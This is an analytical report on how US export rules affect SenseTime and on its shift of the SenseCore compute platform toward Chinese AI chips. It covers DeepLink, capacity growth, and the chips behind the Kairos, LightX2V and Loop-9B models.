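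The rule's geographical reach is also uncertain. BIS's summary refers to overseas data centres, but its fuller description covers data centres "wherever located". Under the wider wording, a Chinese telecom operator that provides SenseTime with A100s it bought before the 2022 limits might need a licence to continue. BIS would have trouble enforcing this inside China, and the threat of export restrictions would do little to deter an operator that already can't buy such chips without a licence.

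### Does SenseTime rent abroad?

Reports about renting abroad mostly concern other Chinese companies. In the summer of 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the start-up Moonshot AI had gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to China Money Network. No similar report about SenseTime has emerged, though a private rental contract could easily go unreported. SenseTime's results for 2023 named SenseCore sites only in Chinese cities. The rule may therefore affect SenseTime less than companies that planned to rely on foreign data centres.

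*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans after the rule appeared. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

Smaller rentals, which the rule still allows, were also becoming harder to find. Before the rule, Nvidia had reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026). The rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that by 1 December Nvidia had told partners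 in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments.

SenseTime might even gain some business from this. It rents out computing power inside China, and Chinese companies that lose access to foreign data centres will need to find capacity at home. How much it can offer them depends on the chips it can still add to SenseCore.

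## SenseTime's move to Chinese chips, to December 2026

SenseTime began adding Chinese AI accelerators to SenseCore well before the United States restricted the H20 in 2025. In March 2024 it reported that customers could use Huawei Ascend and Cambricon chips for training, fine-tuning and inference. A year later SenseTime said it was running clusters of Chinese chips commercially on a large scale, and it named Hygon, MetaX and Biren as additional suppliers.

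### Why switching chips is hard

An AI model consists of basic calculations called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operator needs code written for the chip that runs it. Nvidia supplies this code for its GPUs through a software platform called CUDA, which most AI developers have relied on for years. To move a model to an Ascend chip, engineers have to find or write an Ascend version of every operator the model uses. A missing operator makes the model fail, and a poorly written one makes it run slowly.

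Engineers also have to fit the work to the chip's memory. A model with 9 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 18 gigabytes, and the chip has to move that data to its calculating circuits fast enough to keep the circuits busy. Code that divides the work into the right pieces for an Nvidia GPU may leave a chip with a different memory layout waiting for data.

Large training jobs also depend on fast links between chips, and a single slow chip can hold up the whole cluster. Mixing chips from several makers makes training harder, because engineers have to divide the work so that each type of chip finishes its share at the same time.

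CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, says that chip designs and their software remain relatively closed, which makes it costly to move models between platforms (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). SenseTime helped develop a partial remedy called DeepLink, a software layer between Chinese chips and common programming tools such as PyTorch. It has more than 300 standard operators. In March 2024 SenseTime said that DeepLink covered 99.5% of the large-model computing that CUDA supports. That figure measures which calculations are available, not how fast they run.

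SenseTime has also worked on communication between chips. In March 2025 it said it could run one training job across 5,000 chips of different types at 95% of the efficiency of a cluster with a single type. SenseTime's *Interim Report 2025* added that the chips were Chinese and that the cluster had run stably for up to a month. The 95% figure compares clusters of different chips with clusters of a single type, so it does not show how the chips perform against Nvidia's. The cluster was half the size of the largest GPU clusters SenseTime had reported a year earlier.

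A better measure of speed is utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical computing power that a model uses. SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* puts utilization on common Chinese chips at up to 2.5 times the manufacturer's baseline. The company does not give the baseline. A baseline of 16% would mean utilization of up to 40%, roughly what large training runs on Nvidia GPUs achieve, while a baseline of 8% would mean up to 20%.

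### The Computing Power Mall and clusters abroad

SenseTime launched the SenseCore Computing Power Mall at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The programme in SenseTime's *Forum Introduction* lists Huawei, Hygon and Cambricon at the launch ceremony. SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025* says more than a dozen chip suppliers take part. Customers can combine computing power from different chipmakers with SenseTime's software tools and with models for particular industries.

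SenseTime benefits from having many suppliers mainly because a shortage at one does less damage. This risk exists at Huawei, whose chips face limits on both production capacity and software, according to *China's AI labs race to build custom AI chips* (Li, 2026). But neither the list of suppliers nor the annual report shows how many chips each supplier has delivered.

SenseTime also says it was the first to fully adapt to Huawei's 384-chip system, meaning it did the software work that makes a model run correctly and fast on those chips. Huawei first exhibited the system at the same conference, and *2025WAIC全景观察* (杨 and 郑, 2025) reported that its 384 chips could work together like a single computer. Notebookcheck identifies them as Ascend 910Cs and explains that the dense design makes up for weaker individual chips. Connecting the chips this way eases the communication problem within each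 group of 384, but a larger training job still has to link several groups. SenseTime says it can deliver everything from the liquid-cooled cluster to the software platform, but it doesn't say how many of these systems SenseCore has.

SenseTime has deployed a cluster of Chinese chips in Saudi Arabia, which it calls China's first such cluster overseas. Its annual report does not name the chips or give the cluster's size. The report describes the project as a test of an "asset-light" way of expanding abroad, so a local partner probably owns much of the hardware.

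SenseTime and Hong Kong Science Park are planning a larger project in Hong Kong, a centre with Chinese chips that would reach 40,000 petaFLOPS by 2030, about as much as all of SenseCore had in March 2026. In July 2026 SenseTime launched a "Galaxy Plan" with nearly 20 partners to strengthen the supply of domestic computing power, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Lin-gang companies showcase latest innovations at WAIC*.

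### SenseTime's own chip companies

SenseTime has designed its own chips, but mostly for running models and processing images. In its results for 2022, it said it had developed several AI inference chips and image signal processors, which improve the raw picture from a camera. The image processors were in mass production by mid-2023, according to SenseTime's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2023*.

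Sunrise, the venture most relevant to SenseCore, grew out of SenseTime's chip unit and designs GPUs for inference. SenseTime's 2025 interim report, which calls it only "the AI GPU chip company", says that the group deconsolidated it at the start of that year. SenseTime therefore stopped including Sunrise's revenue and assets in its own accounts, as a parent normally does when it gives up control, though it can still hold a minority stake. The 2025 annual report lists high-performance inference GPUs among the products of SenseTime's "ecosystem" companies, but its business review does not give the size of any remaining stake.

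The loss of control also makes the GPU company less likely to fall under the suspended Affiliates Rule, which would cover companies at least half owned by listed ones. If the whole SenseTime group no longer controls the GPU company, Beijing SenseTime is unlikely to own half of it.

In March 2026, SenseTime announced that a second business, which makes AI chips for devices such as cameras, had also raised outside money and become independent. Neither company makes a replacement for Nvidia's training chips. Inference GPUs can still help indirectly, because running finished models on them frees more powerful chips for training.

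### Kairos: a small model trained on Chinese chips

SenseTime's strongest claim about training concerns Kairos, a world model it released with partners in December 2025. A world model predicts how a physical scene will change, which can help a robot plan its movements. SenseTime's 2025 annual report says Kairos went through "full-process training on domestic computing clusters" and was the first world model to generate moving scenes in real time on Chinese chips.

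The report does not name the chips or give their number or the length of the training run. It gives the size of one version, Kairos 3.0-4B, whose name indicates about 4 billion parameters. SenseTime's language model of August 2023 had 123 billion, about 30 times as many. The number of parameters only partly determines how much computing is needed, and training on video can require a great deal even for a small model. Still, a company could be able to train a 4-billion-parameter model on Chinese chips but not its largest models.

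The same report quotes a speed test in which Kairos 3.0-4B ran 72 times as fast as Cosmos 2.5, Nvidia's world model. Both models ran on Nvidia's A800, which could be exported to China without a licence until October 2023. This does not contradict the training claim, since a developer can train a model on one chip and run it on another, and using the same GPU for both models makes the comparison fairer. But the result reflects the design of Kairos and the software that ran it, so it is not evidence of how fast Chinese chips are.

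SenseTime has since released Kairos 3.1 with Ace Robotics, a company in its ecosystem. The 8-billion-parameter version responds in 125 milliseconds on what the 2026 interim results call "an industry-leading platform". The results do not name the platform's maker.

### LightX2V: a comparison without figures

LightX2V is SenseTime's software for running models that generate video. The annual report says it "outperformed overseas top chips on domestic hardware", despite the less advanced manufacturing of Chinese chips. The report does not name the Chinese or foreign chips, or give the model, video length, resolution or speed.

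These details matter because LightX2V reduces the computation needed to generate a video. A video model typically starts from random noise and removes it in dozens of steps. LightX2V uses step distillation, which trains the model to produce a similar result in far fewer steps, and quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. For example, a Chinese chip that takes four seconds per step would finish a 4-step video in 16 seconds, while a foreign chip that takes one second per step would need 40 seconds for a 40-step video.

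A fair test of the hardware would use the same shortened model on both chips. SenseTime's description does not make clear whether it did this, though the difference may not matter to customers who only want cheap video. Either way, the claim covers inference, not training.

### Loop-9B on more than ten makers' chips

On 17 November 2026 SenseTime released SenseNova Loop-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters that accepts text and images and produces text. It has 32 layers, or stages of calculation, and runs 24 of them twice, which gives it the depth of a 56-layer model without the extra parameters. TechNode's *SenseTime releases open-weight Loop-9B model that reuses layers for deeper computation* (2026) reports SenseTime's claim that the model is competitive on selected tests with Qwen3.8-27B, which is three times its size. 中华网's *SenseNova Loop-9B 正式版* (2026) lists scores of 65.31 for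 Loop-9B and 65.01 for the Qwen model on AIDABench, a data analysis test, and 41.36 and 44.60 respectively on NL2Repo, a coding test.

More than ten Chinese chipmakers had adapted SenseNova Loop-9B to their chips by the day of its release, including Huawei, Cambricon, Hygon, Biren, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX. According to 每日经济新闻's *寒武纪完成商汤SenseNova Loop-9B适配* (2026), Cambricon announced its adaptation that day. The chipmakers may have started early, because SenseTime had already released a preview version with the same basic design. SenseTime said in August that its SenseNova U1 model had also run on more than ten Chinese platforms on its first day.

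This is good evidence that Loop-9B runs on those chips, but it does not show which chips SenseTime used to train it. To adapt a model, a chipmaker makes its hardware calculate the right answers from the finished parameters. All the chipmakers worked with the same finished model, so the list of adapted chips would be the same even if SenseTime had trained the model entirely on Nvidia GPUs. Neither TechNode nor Chen identifies the training hardware.

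Running the model also takes much less memory than training it. A compressed version of Loop-9B is about 4.9 gigabytes and needs about 15 gigabytes to work with a very long text. During training, the chips must also store the corrections to each parameter and a record of earlier corrections. Training with a common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 144 gigabytes for 9 billion parameters, excluding intermediate results. Developers usually have to spread that over several chips.

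### SenseCore's growth since March 2025

SenseCore's reported capacity more than doubled in the 17 months to August 2026.

| Date | PetaFLOPS |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 23,000 |
| August 2025 | About 25,000 |
| March 2026 | 40,400 |
| August 2026 | 48,000 |

The increase of 17,400 petaFLOPS between March 2025 and March 2026 can be expressed as a number of chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Ascend 910C can perform about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with 312 trillion for Nvidia's A100.

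17,400,000 trillion ÷ 312 trillion ≈ 55,800 A100s

17,400,000 trillion ÷ 780 trillion ≈ 22,300 Ascend 910Cs

The second figure is equivalent to about 58 of Huawei's 384-chip systems. These figures are equivalents, not counts of chips that SenseTime installed. They are valid only if both totals refer to 16-bit operations. SenseTime specified 16-bit operations for March 2026 but not beside the figure for March 2025.

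SenseTime does not disclose how much of this capacity comes from Chinese chips, and the business reviews in its 2025 annual report and 2026 interim results give no figure. Chinese chips probably accounted for much of the growth, because Nvidia has needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China since April 2025. Some of the growth could also have come from partners connecting Nvidia GPUs they already owned.

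Partners probably own much of the new hardware, as with the earlier growth. SenseCore's capacity rose by about 92% between August 2025 and August 2026. The group's depreciation and amortization, which spread the cost of equipment and other long-lived assets over their useful lives, rose by only 15% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from 637 million to 733 million yuan. If SenseTime had bought most of the new machines itself, this cost would probably have risen faster. The comparison is rough because the total includes offices and the group spun off several businesses between the two periods.

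### Which chips do the training

In its 2026 interim results, SenseTime distinguishes "domestic" from "advanced" compute without defining either term. Given the contrast, advanced compute most likely means Nvidia GPUs.

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of training in which a model produces many sample answers and learns from the ones that score well. SenseTime runs these two tasks separately and uses a mixture of domestic and advanced chips to produce the answers, which is inference and so suits the Chinese chips. For training models on very long texts, SenseTime's results mention only advanced chips, whose memory and links to one another helped the company triple its training speed. SenseTime evidently still relies on advanced chips for at least some of its most demanding training.

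Other Chinese developers seem to divide the work in a similar way. In June 2026, Shen (2026) reported in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that Chinese chips were widely used for inference, but she knew of no top Chinese model whose developer had pre-trained it on them. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of data. A growing number of laboratories were trying to move earlier stages of training to Chinese chips, and Kairos is an example. A month later, according to Li (2026) in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Chinese designers had more than half of China's AI chip market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models.

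In the most impressive recent example, Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer on the Entity List, said that its GLM-5.3-Flash model ran entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial before its release and processed 62 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Chen presents this as a sign that Chinese chips are gaining ground in training, but running a model in a trial is inference, and it is unclear from the description where Zhipu trained it.

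The hardware for larger training runs is improving. In July 2026 the computer maker Sugon exhibited China's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 AI chips, according to China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). Alibaba's chip subsidiary has announced the Zhenwu V900, designed to train and run models with trillions of parameters. The subsidiary plans to start mass production in the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhang (2026), in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*.
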